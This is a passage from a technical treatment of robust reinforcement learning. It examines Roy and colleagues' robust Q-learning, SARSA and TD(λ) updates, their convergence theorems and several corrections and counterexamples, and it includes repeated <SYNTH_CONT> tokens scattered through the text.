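Roy and colleagues drop one of the conditions that define the uncertainty set, which makes the worst case linear in $P^0$ for balls and ellipsoids, as it already is for R-contamination. Their update adds a single, easily computed term to standard Q-learning. However, when $\gamma$ is close to 1, convergence is guaranteed only for tiny uncertainty sets. If the designer chooses the same region for every state-action pair, the term usually has no effect on the learned policy.

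### A sampled part and a penalty

For each state-action pair, the designer supplies a region $U_{s,a}$ of possible simulator errors. Each error $x$ is a list of changes to the next-state probabilities, and its entries sum to zero. The uncertainty set is the nominal distribution plus this region:

$$\mathcal P_{s,a}=\{\,p^0+x\;:\;x\in U_{s,a}\,\}.$$

Every member has the form $p^0+x$, so the worst case splits into two parts:

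$$\min_{q\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}q\cdot V\;=\;p^0\cdot V+\min_{x\in U_{s,a}}x\cdot V.$$

The first part is the ordinary expected next-state value, and the value of one sampled next state is an unbiased estimate of it. The second part is a minimum over the region, and the learner could compute this minimum without samples if it knew the region exactly.

It doesn't quite know it. For a ball of radius $\kappa$, the region is

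$$U_{s,a}=\Big\{x:\ \|x\|_2\le\kappa,\ \ \sum_{s'}x(s')=0,\ \ -p^0(s')\le x(s')\le 1-p^0(s')\ \text{for all } s'\Big\}.$$

The last condition contains $p^0$. Without it, what remains is the proxy set $\hat U_{s,a}$, here the plain ball of zero-sum errors, which the designer can write down in advance. Let $\hat\rho_{s,a}(V)=-\min_{x\in\hat U_{s,a}}x\cdot V$ be the resulting penalty. It is never negative, because "no error" is always in the set. The robust update is then

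$$Q_{t+1}(s_t,a_t)=\eta_t\Big[r_t+\gamma\max_bQ_t(s_{t+1},b)-\gamma\,\hat\rho_{s_t,a_t}(V_t)\Big]+(1-\eta_t)\,Q_t(s_t,a_t),$$

with $V_t(s)=\max_bQ_t(s,b)$. Roy and colleagues add the same penalty to SARSA and TD learning.

The split removes the bias of the naive approach. In the earlier example with next states worth 0 and 1 and a possible shift of 0.1, the naive targets averaged 0.45 instead of the correct 0.4. With the split, the learner computes $1-0.1=0.9$ after the good state and $0-0.1=-0.1$ after the bad one, which average 0.4. The target of $-0.1$ is lower than the value of any state, but this does no harm because only the average matters.

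For an ellipsoid $x^\top Ax\le1$, with $\mathbf 1$ for the vector of ones, the penalty is

$$\hat\rho(V)=\sqrt{V^\top A^{-1}V-\frac{(\mathbf 1^\top A^{-1}V)^2}{\mathbf 1^\top A^{-1}\mathbf 1}},$$

which for a ball reduces to the familiar $\kappa\|V-\bar V\|_2$. Roy and colleagues also allow regions of the form $\|Bx\|_1\le1$. If such a region is an ℓ1 ball of radius $\kappa$, the penalty is $\kappa/2$ times the difference between the highest and lowest values.

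The ball's penalty is especially quick to compute. It depends only on the sum of the values and the sum of their squares. One update changes the value of at most one state, so the learner can keep both sums current with a few operations. Closed formulas like this also save a lot of time in planning. In *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, Derman, Men and colleagues (2023) evaluated a fixed policy in a 5×5 maze, once with a closed-form penalty and once by solving each minimisation numerically. Both methods gave the same values, but the closed form took 0.02 seconds and the numerical method took 54.8 seconds.

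### How far the proxy set overshoots

The proxy set contains errors that would make some probabilities negative. Roy and colleagues measure the excess with

$$\beta_{s,a}=\max_{y\in\hat U_{s,a}}\ \min_{x\in U_{s,a}}\|y-x\|_1,\qquad \beta=\max_{s,a}\beta_{s,a}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the largest ℓ1 distance from any point of the proxy set to the true region. Any $y$ in the proxy set therefore has some $x$ in the true region within $\beta$ of it. Since $|(y-x)\cdot V|\le\|y-x\|_1\|V\|_\infty$, the proxy set makes the worst case too low by at most $\beta\|V\|_\infty$.

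As Roy and colleagues point out, $\beta$ is zero exactly when the dropped conditions were redundant, which requires every nominal distribution to be far enough from the boundary of the probability simplex. For a ball, the largest possible cut to a single probability is $\kappa\sqrt{(S-1)/S}$, where $S$ is the number of states. So each state must be reachable from every other in one step, with a probability of roughly $\kappa$ or more. Few problems meet this condition. Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization*, give the example of a grid world, where an agent can't reach distant squares in one step.

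As soon as some next state has nominal probability zero, $\beta$ is positive, and its size is easy to work out. Let $y$ be an error in the ball that lowers the probabilities of some unreachable states by a total of $N$ and raises others by the same total. No permitted error lowers those probabilities at all. Every permitted $x$ therefore differs from $y$ by at least $N$ on the unreachable states, and by at least another $N$ elsewhere, because both vectors sum to zero. The distance is at least $2N$. Spreading the reduction over $m$ unreachable states allows

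$$2N=2\kappa\sqrt{\frac{m(S-m)}{S}}.$$

One unreachable state is enough to make this about $2\kappa$. If at least half of the states are unreachable in one step, the best choice is $m=S/2$ (for even $S$), which gives $\beta=\kappa\sqrt S$. $\beta$ can't be larger, because the zero vector is always permitted and no zero-sum vector in the ball has an ℓ1 norm above $\kappa\sqrt S$. A deterministic transition leaves all states but one unreachable, so it gives the largest possible $\beta$, which is $2\kappa$ with four states and $100\kappa$ with 10,000.

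### The convergence theorem

Theorem 3.3 of Roy and colleagues assumes the usual step-size conditions and

$$\gamma(1+\beta)<1.$$

The table then converges with probability 1 to a limit $\hat Q$ whose relative error is at most

$$\frac{\|\hat Q-Q^*_{\mathcal P}\|_\infty}{\|Q^*_{\mathcal P}\|_\infty}\;\le\;\frac{\gamma\beta}{1-\gamma(1+\beta)}.$$

The proof follows the same path as the one for standard Q-learning. Let $H$ be the robust Bellman operator with the proxy set in place of the true one. The only random part of the target is the value of the sampled next state, so the average target is $(HQ_t)(s_t,a_t)$ and the noise averages out. It remains to show that $H$ is a contraction. The earlier proof for $T_{\mathcal P}$ used the fact that the worst distribution has nonnegative entries and a sum of 1. Vectors in the proxy set can have negative entries, but each is the sum of a genuine distribution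 and a correction with an ℓ1 norm of at most $\beta$. The absolute values of its entries therefore add up to at most $1+\beta$, which gives

$$\|HQ-HQ'\|_\infty\le\gamma(1+\beta)\,\|Q-Q'\|_\infty.$$

If the factor is below 1, $H$ has a single fixed point $\hat Q$, and the updates converge to it.

The error bound compares this fixed point with the true one. Applied to the same table, $H$ and $T_{\mathcal P}$ differ by at most $\gamma\beta$ times the largest entry. Hence

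$$\|\hat Q-Q^*_{\mathcal P}\|_\infty\le\|H\hat Q-HQ^*_{\mathcal P}\|_\infty+\|HQ^*_{\mathcal P}-T_{\mathcal P}Q^*_{\mathcal P}\|_\infty\le\gamma(1+\beta)\|\hat Q-Q^*_{\mathcal P}\|_\infty+\gamma\beta\|Q^*_{\mathcal P}\|_\infty,$$

and solving for the error gives the theorem. Roy and colleagues take a slightly longer route to the same expression.

At $\gamma=0.9$ and $\beta=0.01$ the bound is about 10%. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\beta=0.005$ it is about 98%, even though $\beta$ is half as large. A table filled with zeros has a relative error of 100%, so the second bound is nearly useless. In general, the bound reaches 100% when $\beta$ is half of the largest value the theorem allows.

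The condition on the discount factor also limits the radius. If $\beta=\kappa\sqrt S$, as in any problem with a deterministic transition and an even number of states, the condition becomes $\kappa<(1-\gamma)/(\gamma\sqrt S)$. The table gives these limits on $\kappa$.

| $\gamma$ | Limit on $\beta$ | Limit on $\kappa$, 4 states | 100 states | 10,000 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.056 | 0.011 | 0.0011 |
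| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.0051 | 0.0010 | 0.00010 |
| 0.999 | 0.0010 | 0.00050 | 0.00010 | 0.000010 |

Moving probability $\delta$ from one state to another produces an error of Euclidean length $\sqrt2\,\delta$. With 100 states and $\gamma=0.99$, the theorem therefore covers shifts of at most 0.0007 between two states, and a simulator that accurate would hardly need a robust algorithm.

Derman and colleagues derived nearly the same limit in a different way. Their operators contract if the radius is at most $(1-\gamma-\epsilon)/(\gamma\sqrt S)$ for some positive $\epsilon$. They explain that the limit falls as $\gamma$ grows because a longer time horizon requires a tighter level of uncertainty. Their second assumption, which keeps the operators monotone, is even stricter, since it forces the radius to zero wherever some next state has nominal probability zero.

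Wang and Zou object that the 2017 condition is stringent and rules out discount factors close to 1, which is consistent with the numbers. They also call the relaxation pessimistic because the relaxed set is no longer centred on the nominal kernel. That reason is wrong for a ball, because $p^0+\hat U_{s,a}$ is centred exactly on $p^0$. The pessimism comes from the vectors with negative entries. Their own algorithm, for the contamination set, needs no proxy set and no condition on $\gamma$.

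Another limitation of the theorem is that Roy and colleagues define an "$\varepsilon$-optimal policy" by the error of its Q-table, and a small error in the table can mean a large loss for the policy that acts on it. If no entry is off by more than $e$, the greedy action in any state is within $2e$ of the best one. The agent may make such a mistake at every step, so its total discounted loss can be up to $2e/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.9$, a 10% error in the table allows a loss of about twice the largest robust value. If all rewards are nonnegative, no policy can lose that much, so the bound gives no guarantee about the policy's performance.

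### One region for all pairs leaves the policy unchanged

If the proxy set is the same for every state-action pair, as with a ball of a single radius, the update at any given moment subtracts the same number for every pair. Roy and colleagues describe this extra step for a ball as "adding fixed noise during every update", although the number subtracted is not random.

A constant subtracted from every reward does not affect which policy is best. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, lists this among the basic properties of discounted processes. Here the constant depends on the values themselves, so one more step is necessary. Write $Q^*$ for the ordinary optimal Q-function under $P^0$ and $V^*$ for its values, and try the table $\hat Q=Q^*-c$ with some number $c$. Errors sum to zero, so shifting all values by $c$ leaves the penalty at $\hat\rho(V^*)$. Applying $H$ gives

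$$H(Q^*-c)=Q^*-\gamma c-\gamma\hat\rho(V^*).$$

The table is a fixed point if the right-hand side equals $Q^*-c$, which happens for

$$c=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\hat\rho(V^*).$$

There is no other fixed point. At any fixed point the penalty is a constant, so the table is the optimal Q-function for rewards reduced by that constant, which is again $Q^*$ minus a constant. Subtracting the same amount from every entry doesn't change their order, so the greedy action in every state is the one that standard Q-learning finds.

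This argument uses no condition on $\gamma$ or $\beta$. It also shows that exact sweeps over the whole table converge for any radius, because each sweep is an ordinary value iteration sweep plus a shift that converges to $c$. The condition $\gamma(1+\beta)<1$ is sufficient but not necessary for such sweeps. The argument doesn't extend to updates of single entries in arbitrary order, for which the theorem still needs the condition.

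The true uncertainty set behaves differently. In an example with four states, the rewards are constant at 0.1, 0.05, 0.01 and 0, and the only action in each state leads back to that state. For $\gamma=0.99$ and $\kappa=0.001$, the values are as follows.

| Reward per step | Standard value | Robust value, true set | Limit with the proxy set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 9.28 | 9.22 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 4.65 | 4.22 |
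| 0.01 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.22 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.78 |

With the true set, nature can lower the value of the best state a lot, but it can't lower the value of the worst state, because any move from there leads to a better one. The proxy set lowers the values of all four states by 0.78. In the worst state, it does this by reducing the probability of reaching better states below zero, which produces a negative value in a process without negative rewards. The largest error is 8.4% of the largest robust value, well within the theorem's bound of 25%. But the differences between the states' values, on which a policy depends, are exactly the same as in the standard values.

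The chain of Li and colleagues, with its late reward on the left and its safe one on the right, shows how a proxy set can lead to the wrong choice. A true ℓ2 uncertainty set with a radius of 0.015 includes the near-copy, in which each move fails with probability 0.01. With a hundred risky moves, the worst-case value of going left is at most 0.37, so a robust agent goes right. With one proxy ball for all state-action pairs, the fixed point ranks left above right at any radius.

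The problem also affects later work. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Least Squares Policy Iteration with Provable Performance Guarantees* (Panaganti and Kalathil, 2020) adopts the 2017 uncertainty set, and its example of a proxy set is a ball with the same radius for every state-action pair. In the tabular case, such a ball would not change the optimal policy either. Roy and colleagues also assume a single region for all pairs when they turn to large state spaces.

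### The claim about standard Q-learning

Roy and colleagues argue in their Remark 3.5 that standard Q-learning does not converge to the robust Q-function, and that the distance between the two tables can be arbitrarily large. They give the difference at a state-action pair as the one-step penalty $\hat\rho_{s,a}$, evaluated at the robust values. The first point is correct, but the formula is wrong because it counts the penalty only once, although it recurs at every later step. With a shared proxy set, the gap between the standard table and the limit of the robust algorithm is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the one-step penalty. In the four-state example, the one-step penalty is 0.0079 and the gap is 0.78, which is 99 times as large.

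So the tables can be even further apart than Remark 3.5 suggests. But the paper's introduction makes a stronger claim, that the standard algorithms converge to *policies* that may be arbitrarily worse than the optimal one. The remark can't support this, because with a shared proxy set the gap between the tables can be arbitrarily large while the greedy policies agree in every state.

Other work does prove that the nominal optimal policy can lose a lot in the worst case. In their study of learning with a generative model, Panaganti and Kalathil construct an uncertainty set with two kernels for which this policy's worst-case value falls short of the robust optimum by an amount of order $1/(1-\gamma)$, the largest order possible with bounded rewards. *Online Policy Optimization for Robust MDP* (2022) gives a finite-horizon example in which the nominal optimal policy does worse in the worst case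 than choosing actions at random. Only one choice matters in that example, and the nominally better action is only slightly more likely to reach a good state, so a small perturbation is enough to eliminate its advantage.

Standard Q-learning can therefore produce very fragile policies, but the 2017 algorithm doesn't repair them if all state-action pairs share one region.

This conclusion has two exceptions, and the first is tasks that end. The derivation assumes that the process goes on forever, so every policy incurs the penalty equally often. Programs usually fix the value of a terminal state at zero, so the penalty stops when the episode does, which favours short episodes. Suppose an agent can end the episode immediately for a reward of 1 or after ten steps for a reward of 2. At $\gamma=0.99$ the longer route is worth 1.83 without a penalty, but a penalty of more than about 0.097 per step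 makes the immediate exit better. The agent then changes its policy because the longer route has more steps, not because it is more exposed to simulator errors. Several of the tasks on which Roy and colleagues tested their algorithm, such as balancing a pole, also end.

The other exception is unfinished training. The learner subtracts the penalty only from the entry it is updating, so frequently visited entries reflect more of the penalty than the rest. Until the table converges, rarely tried actions look better than they would in standard Q-learning. This can change how the agent explores, and a run that stops early can end with a different policy.

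### Regions that do change the policy

The literature on regularisation gives a general rule for regions that vary between state-action pairs. Regularisation means adding a penalty term to an optimisation problem, and several authors have shown that a robust decision process is equivalent to an ordinary one with a suitable penalty. Kumar and colleagues prove it for zero-sum errors in an ℓp ball whose radius $\kappa_{s,a}$ may depend on the pair. If the radii are small enough that all kernels in the set are valid, the robust backup is

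$$r(s,a)+\gamma\,p^0\cdot V-\gamma\,\kappa_{s,a}\,D(V).$$

Here $D(V)$ measures how much the values differ across states. For an ℓ2 ball it is $\|V-\bar V\|_2$, and for an ℓ1 ball it is half the difference between the highest and lowest values. The robust policy picks the action that maximizes the whole expression. If the radii differ, the last term penalizes the actions whose outcomes the designer trusts least the most. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) still uses these formulas, evaluating policies under such sets by standard TD learning with a correction term.

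In the earlier choice between action A, which always yields 5, and action B, which yields 10 or 1, the spread $D(V)$ was 7.87 and B's nominal advantage was 0.5. The robust agent prefers A when B's radius exceeds A's by more than $0.5/7.87\approx0.064$. With radii of 0.05 for A and 0.2 for B, A is worth 4.61 and B 3.93.

A designer may well have good reason to use different radii for different actions. A simulator of a walking robot might be accurate for slow steps and poor for fast ones, and a larger radius for fast steps would make the robot more careful with them. But the designer then supplies all the information about which actions are risky. The algorithm contributes only the factor $D(V)$, which measures how much is at stake in the process as a whole, not what a particular action could lead to.

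So far nature has had a separate budget of size $\kappa$ for each action. Derman and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues also study sets in which nature has a single budget per state, to divide among the actions there. The penalty is then proportional to $\|\pi_s\|_2$, the length of the vector of action probabilities in that state. This length is 1 for a policy that always takes the same action and 0.71 for one that chooses evenly between two. Randomizing lowers the penalty because nature has to spread its budget over more actions, so the optimal policy can be random even if the budget is the same in every state. For the ℓ2 case, Kumar and colleagues show that the agent takes each sufficiently good action with a probability proportional to its advantage over the robust value of the state.

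Unlike Kumar and colleagues, Derman and colleagues do not require the errors in the probabilities to sum to zero, so their penalty contains $\|V\|_2$ in place of $\|V-\bar V\|_2$. Kumar and colleagues call dropping this requirement unrealistic, since the perturbed "probabilities" need not sum to 1. Oddly, adding the same constant to all rewards also changes the size of the penalty with $\|V\|_2$.

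A designer who knows which transitions are impossible can build a better proxy set. Kumar and colleagues suggest requiring that errors leave the probabilities of impossible next states at zero. Applying this to each state-action pair replaces the full ball with a ball over only the reachable next states. If each of these has a nominal probability of at least $\kappa$, the probability constraints are redundant, $\beta$ is zero, and Theorem 3.3 guarantees convergence to the exact robust Q-function for every $\gamma$ below 1. The learner still doesn't need to know the probabilities.

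The penalty now depends only on the values that an action can lead to. For action B these are 10 and 1, and the vector of their deviations from their average has length 6.36. At a radius of 0.2, B's worst case is 4.23. Action A has only one possible outcome, so it has no penalty, keeps its value of 5, and is the better choice at any radius above 0.08. Like the chi-square and KL sets, this region does not protect against next states that never occur in the simulator.

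## Robust SARSA and robust TD learning

Roy and colleagues use the penalty $\hat\rho$ from robust Q-learning in SARSA too. The sampled part of the target now contains the action that the learner actually takes next:

$$Q_{t+1}(s_t,a_t)=\eta_t\big[r_t+\gamma\,Q_t(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})-\gamma\,\hat\rho_{s_t,a_t}(V_t)\big]+(1-\eta_t)\,Q_t(s_t,a_t).$$

As before, $V_t(s)=\max_bQ_t(s,b)$. With a fixed probability $\delta$, the learner explores by picking $a_{t+1}$ uniformly at random from all actions. Otherwise it takes the action with the largest entry.

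The paper's Corollary 3.6 extends the guarantee for robust Q-learning to this update, with the same condition $\gamma(1+\beta)<1$ and error bound. If $\beta=0$, the limit is supposed to be exactly $Q^*_{\mathcal P}$. The paper gives no separate proof, and the corollary is false when $\delta$ is fixed.

### A counterexample with one state

Suppose a process has one state and two actions, with costs 0 and 1 (rewards 0 and −1). Both actions lead back to the same state, so only one transition distribution is possible, the penalty is zero and $\beta=0$. According to the corollary, the table should converge to the optimal values, which are 0 for the good action and −1 for the bad one.

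Let $\gamma=0.9$ and $\delta=0.1$. Half of the exploratory choices fall on the bad action, so the learner takes it in 5% of all steps. Let $W$ be the average value of the next action. In the limit,

$$W=0.95\,Q(\text{good})+0.05\,Q(\text{bad}),\qquad Q(\text{good})=0.9\,W,\qquad Q(\text{bad})=-1+0.9\,W.$$

Substituting gives $W=-0.05+0.9W$, so $W=-0.5$. The good action's value tends to −0.45 instead of 0, and the bad action's value tends to −1.45. Longer training doesn't remove this error, because the target includes the expected loss from all future exploration. At $\gamma=0.99$ the error is 4.95.

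Singh and colleagues proved that when the agent never stops exploring at a fixed rate, SARSA's table converges to a unique limit, and that acting greedily on this limit, apart from the compulsory exploration, is the best policy for an agent that must explore at that rate. This limit may even be more useful than $Q^*$ if the deployed agent's motors sometimes execute the wrong command. But it differs from $Q^*$, and its greedy actions can differ too. In their three-state example, exploring half of the time reverses the order of two actions. Robust SARSA with a radius of zero is ordinary SARSA, so the example also contradicts the corollary.

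Fixed exploration causes another problem when the radius is positive. The sampled part of the target averages over exploratory actions, while the penalty uses the greedy values $V_t$. The two parts therefore no longer add up to the worst-case expectation of any one list of values. A consistent version would compute the penalty from

$$W_t(s)=(1-\delta)\max_bQ_t(s,b)+\delta\cdot\text{average}_b\,Q_t(s,b).$$

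If two tables differ by at most $d$, their lists $W$ also differ by at most $d$, so the contraction proof for robust Q-learning applies with the same factor, $\gamma(1+\beta)$. If $\beta=0$, the limit is the robust Q-function of the best policy that explores at rate $\delta$.

### Exploration that fades

The classical remedy is to let exploration fade over time, which is how ordinary SARSA reaches $Q^*$. The theorem of Singh and colleagues also assumes that the learner can reach every state from every other. Nobody seems to have published a robust version, but the classical proof extends to the robust case.

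Let $H$ again be the robust Bellman operator with the proxy set. The average target of robust SARSA is $(HQ_t)(s_t,a_t)+u_t$, where

$$u_t=\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[Q_t(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})-\max_bQ_t(s_{t+1},b)\big].$$

The difference in the bracket is zero unless the learner explores. If $\delta_t$ is the largest exploration probability in any state at time $t$, then $|u_t|\le2\gamma\delta_t\|Q_t\|_\infty$. A convergence result by Bertsekas, which Singh and colleagues reproduce in an appendix, still holds with an extra term of this kind if the term's ratio to $1+\|Q_t\|_\infty$ tends to zero. This ratio tends to zero because $\delta_t$ does. The other requirements are the same as for robust Q-learning.

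If exploration fades and $\gamma(1+\beta)<1$, robust SARSA converges to the same table as robust Q-learning, the error bound in Corollary 3.6 is correct, and the greedy values in the penalty are the right ones. But robust SARSA also has the main weakness of robust Q-learning, which is that it ends up with the standard optimal policy if all state-action pairs share one region.

### Evaluating a fixed policy in the worst case

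An engineer may already have a policy, such as a hand-written controller or the result of standard training, and want to know before deployment how badly it could do. Averaging its rewards over many simulator runs doesn't answer this because, as Wang and Zou point out in their policy gradient paper, such averages estimate the value only under the kernel that generates the samples. Off-policy learners can often correct for data from the wrong policy by reweighting the data with probability ratios, but here the learner knows neither the nominal transition probabilities nor the worst-case ones.

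Larger algorithms also use worst-case evaluation. In actor-critic methods, an actor adjusts the policy, and a critic estimates the values that determine the direction of the adjustment. The robust policy gradient depends on the robust Q-function, so the critic has to estimate worst-case values. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same kind of estimate for problems where the agent must also keep a second quantity within a limit under every kernel in the set.

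Robust TD(0) evaluates a policy $\pi$ with the update

$$V_{t+1}(s_t)=(1-\eta_t)\,V_t(s_t)+\eta_t\big[r_t+\gamma V_t(s_{t+1})-\gamma\,\hat\rho_{s_t,a_t}(V_t)\big],$$

where the policy chooses $a_t$. Exploration causes no difficulty here, because the aim is to find the value of this policy, including any randomness in it.

For example, suppose a machine earns 1 per step while it works and nothing while it is broken. Under the given policy, a working machine breaks with probability 0.1 per step, and a broken one returns to work with probability 0.5. At $\gamma=0.9$ the standard values are 8.59 for "working" and 7.03 for "broken". The uncertainty set is a ball of radius 0.071, which allows nature to shift 0.05 of probability between the two states. All nominal probabilities are at least 0.1, so $\beta=0$. The penalty is 0.05 times the difference between the two values.

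Suppose the learner starts from the standard values. They differ by 1.56, so the penalty is 0.078, and the update subtracts 0.070 after discounting. If a working machine keeps working, the target is $1+0.9\times8.59-0.07=8.66$. If it breaks, the target is $1+0.9\times7.03-0.07=7.26$. With a step size of 0.1, the first outcome raises the entry for "working" slightly, to 8.60, and the second lowers it to 8.46. The average target is 8.52, below the current 8.59, so the entry tends to fall. The values settle at 7.89 for "working" and 6.33 for "broken". These are exactly the values in an environment where a working machine breaks with probability 0.15 and a broken one recovers with probability 0.45.

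Both values have fallen by 0.70 because the ball is the same in both states. Robust TD is still useful here because the deduction depends on how much a policy's own values vary. It can therefore reverse the order of two given policies, even with a shared ball that leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Suppose the next state is always one of two states with equal probability. One policy earns 2 in the first state and 0 in the second, and another earns 0.95 in both. From the first state, they are worth 11 and 9.5 under the nominal kernel, but 9.2 and 9.5 if nature can shift 0.1 of probability.

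Maity (2025) also uses the name "Robust TD", in *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data*, for an algorithm that protects against corrupted reward observations, not against a wrong kernel. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Policy Evaluation for Robust Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a separate robust TD method for agents that maximise their average reward per step.

### Robust TD(λ)

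TD(0) passes information back one state at a time. If a reward arrives only at the end of a hundred moves, as in the chain of Li and colleagues, and the learner updates each state on leaving it, the first state's value doesn't change until about the hundredth run. TD(λ) speeds this up by also adjusting the states visited earlier, by an amount that shrinks with the time since the visit. The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the amount shrinks.

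Roy and colleagues define a robust version for a policy that takes a fixed action $\pi(s)$ in each state. The learner simulates one run after another, and each run ends at a random time that may not depend on the future. During run $t$ the values $V_t$ stay fixed, and the learner computes a *robust temporal difference* at every step $m$:

$$\tilde d_m=r_m+\gamma V_t(s_{m+1})-V_t(s_m)-\gamma\,\hat\rho_{s_m,\pi(s_m)}(V_t).$$

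This is the amount by which the penalised target exceeds the current value. Each state also has an *eligibility trace* $z_m(s)$, which starts at zero and records how recently the run passed through the state:

$$z_m(s)=\gamma\lambda\,z_{m-1}(s)+\begin{cases}1&\text{if }s_m=s\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In a variant, the trace restarts at exactly 1 on every visit instead of growing. At the end of a run of $N_t$ steps, the learner updates all values together:

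$$V_{t+1}(s)=V_t(s)+\eta_t\sum_{m=0}^{N_t-1}z_m(s)\,\tilde d_m.$$

Theorem 3.9 uses $\rho=\max_s\sum_{m}z_m(s)$, the largest total weight that any state's trace accumulates. If $\gamma(1+\rho\beta)<1$, the theorem guarantees convergence to within a relative error of $\gamma\beta/(1-\gamma(1+\rho\beta))$ of the policy's robust value. When $\beta=0$, the limit equals the robust value.

The proof treats the update as a noisy step towards an operator $H_t$, as in the Q-learning proof. If the penalty uses the true set, every temporal difference has mean zero at the true robust value function. Replacing the true set with the proxy set changes each penalty by at most $\beta\|V\|_\infty$. These errors have a total weight of $\rho$ in a state's trace, so the condition contains $\rho\beta$. The remaining step is to show that $H_t$ is a contraction.

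### Two corrections to Theorem 3.9

For ordinary TD(λ), the theorem gives $\rho=\gamma\lambda/(1-\gamma\lambda)$. But the trace of a state that the run visits once is 1 at the visit, then $\gamma\lambda$, then $(\gamma\lambda)^2$ and so on, and these weights add up to

$$1+\gamma\lambda+(\gamma\lambda)^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-\gamma\lambda}.$$

The printed value omits the initial 1. Repeated visits increase the plain sum further, but the proof divides by the total weight at the visits themselves, so $1/(1-\gamma\lambda)$ is still the correct constant. For $\gamma=0.9$, the correction changes the limit on $\beta$ as follows.

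| $\lambda$ | $\rho$ as printed | $\rho$ corrected | Limit on $\beta$ as printed | Limit on $\beta$ corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | none | 0.111 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 1.82 | 0.136 | 0.061 |
| 0.9 | 4.26 | 5.26 | 0.026 | 0.021 |

The difference matters most at $\lambda=0$. With the printed value, robust TD(0) would converge for every $\gamma$ below 1, however large the proxy set, but the corrected value gives the condition $\gamma(1+\beta)<1$, the same as for Q-learning.

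A process with two states shows that the printed version is wrong. Each state leads only to itself. The good state pays 1 per step and the bad state pays 0, so at $\gamma=0.9$ they are worth 10 and 0. The designer trusts the simulator completely in the good state but allows a shift of 0.2 in the bad one. The robust value of the bad state is still 0, because any real shift would lead to the good state. But the proxy set also contains a "probability" of −0.2 of reaching the good state. Once the good state's value has settled at 10, the target for a bad-state value $V$ below 10 is

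$$0.9\,V-0.9\times0.2\,(10-V)=1.08\,V-1.8.$$

This is always lower than $V$, so every update lowers the value, widens the gap between the two states and increases the next penalty. The value therefore falls without limit. Here $\beta=0.4$ and $\gamma(1+\beta)=1.26$, so the corrected theorem rightly excludes this case.

The proof has another gap, which affects only positive $\lambda$. At each step, it combines the sampled next state and the penalty into one expectation under the worst distribution. It then treats the whole run as if it were drawn from these worst distributions, so that the values from successive steps largely cancel. But the simulator draws the run from $P^0$. A state drawn from the worst distribution after step $m$ is usually not the state in which step $m+1$ begins, so the values don't cancel in this way.

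In their work on least squares policy iteration, Panaganti and Kalathil explain why the exact robust TD(λ) operator is hard to estimate from samples. It is a weighted average of repeated applications of the policy's robust Bellman operator, with weight $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{n-1}$ on $n$ applications. Each extra application computes its penalty from values that already include the later penalties, and these nested minima are very hard to estimate from samples. Simulated traces instead compute every penalty from the current $V$, which gives a different operator. The two operators agree at $\lambda=0$, and Panaganti and Kalathil prove that the policy's robust value is a fixed point of both if the uncertainty set is exact. The exact operator is always a contraction, but their proof that the simulated one is a contraction, which also covers value functions built from features, needs an additional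 condition. Even with an exact set, that condition can hold only for discount factors below 1/2, though they report good results in experiments that violate it.

For tables, a simple calculation gives a condition that doesn't rely on the faulty step. Let $\chi$ be the largest ℓ1 norm of any error in the set that the algorithm uses. If two lists of values differ by at most $d$, the ordinary part of TD(λ) reduces the difference to at most $d\,\gamma(1-\lambda)/(1-\gamma\lambda)$. The penalties differ by at most $\chi d$ at each step, and the traces add them up with total weight $1/(1-\gamma\lambda)$. For runs long enough that their ends don't matter, the contraction factor is therefore at most

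$$\frac{\gamma(1-\lambda+\chi)}{1-\gamma\lambda},$$

which is below 1 exactly when $\gamma(1+\chi)<1$, whatever the value of $\lambda$. For a ball, $\chi$ is at most $\kappa\sqrt S$. If at least half of an even number of states are unreachable in one step from some state, this equals $\beta$, and the condition is the same as for Q-learning. In problems where $\beta$ is small or zero, it is stricter.

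The limit doesn't depend on $\lambda$ either, so the traces affect how fast the values converge but not their final accuracy. Values for which the average robust temporal difference is zero in every state are a fixed point for every $\lambda$, and under this condition there is only one fixed point. Its relative error is at most $\gamma\beta/(1-\gamma(1+\beta))$.

### Updates for the contamination set

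The R-contamination set avoids the proxy set and its conditions. In their 2021 paper, Wang and Zou write that their robust Q-learning method extends readily to TD and SARSA, but they don't spell out the updates. For TD(0) the update is

$$V_{t+1}(s_t)=(1-\eta_t)\,V_t(s_t)+\eta_t\big[r_t+\gamma(1-R)\,V_t(s_{t+1})+\gamma R\min_sV_t(s)\big].$$

For SARSA it is

$$Q_{t+1}(s_t,a_t)=\eta_t\Big[r_t+\gamma(1-R)\,Q_t(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})+\gamma R\min_s\sum_a\pi(a|s)\,Q_t(s,a)\Big]+(1-\eta_t)\,Q_t(s_t,a_t).$$

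Wang and Zou (2022) use the SARSA form as the critic and prove that it converges in the tabular case. The policy $\pi$ stays fixed during evaluation, so the minimum is over that policy's values rather than the greedy values. Here too, exploration has to fade for the learner to reach the optimal policy. In the one-state example, the contamination update also ends at −0.45 for any $R$, because the lowest state value is $W$.

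Both updates have an unbiased target because the worst case is linear in $P^0$, and each is, in expectation, a contraction with factor $\gamma$. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* uses a variant that replaces $Q_t(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$ with its average over the policy's actions, which removes the noise from the choice of $a_{t+1}$. The variant also replaces the worst value with a smooth approximation, and its sample complexity is of order $1/\varepsilon^2$.

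For the machine, a contamination share of $R=0.05$ gives values of 8.02 and 6.50, compared with 7.89 and 6.33 for the ball. Starting from the standard values, both methods compute a target of 8.66 when the machine keeps working. When it breaks, the ball's target is 7.26. The contamination target is 7.33, the same as the standard target, because the machine is already in its worst state and the update subtracts nothing.

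## Robust Q-learning when a fixed share of transitions is arbitrary

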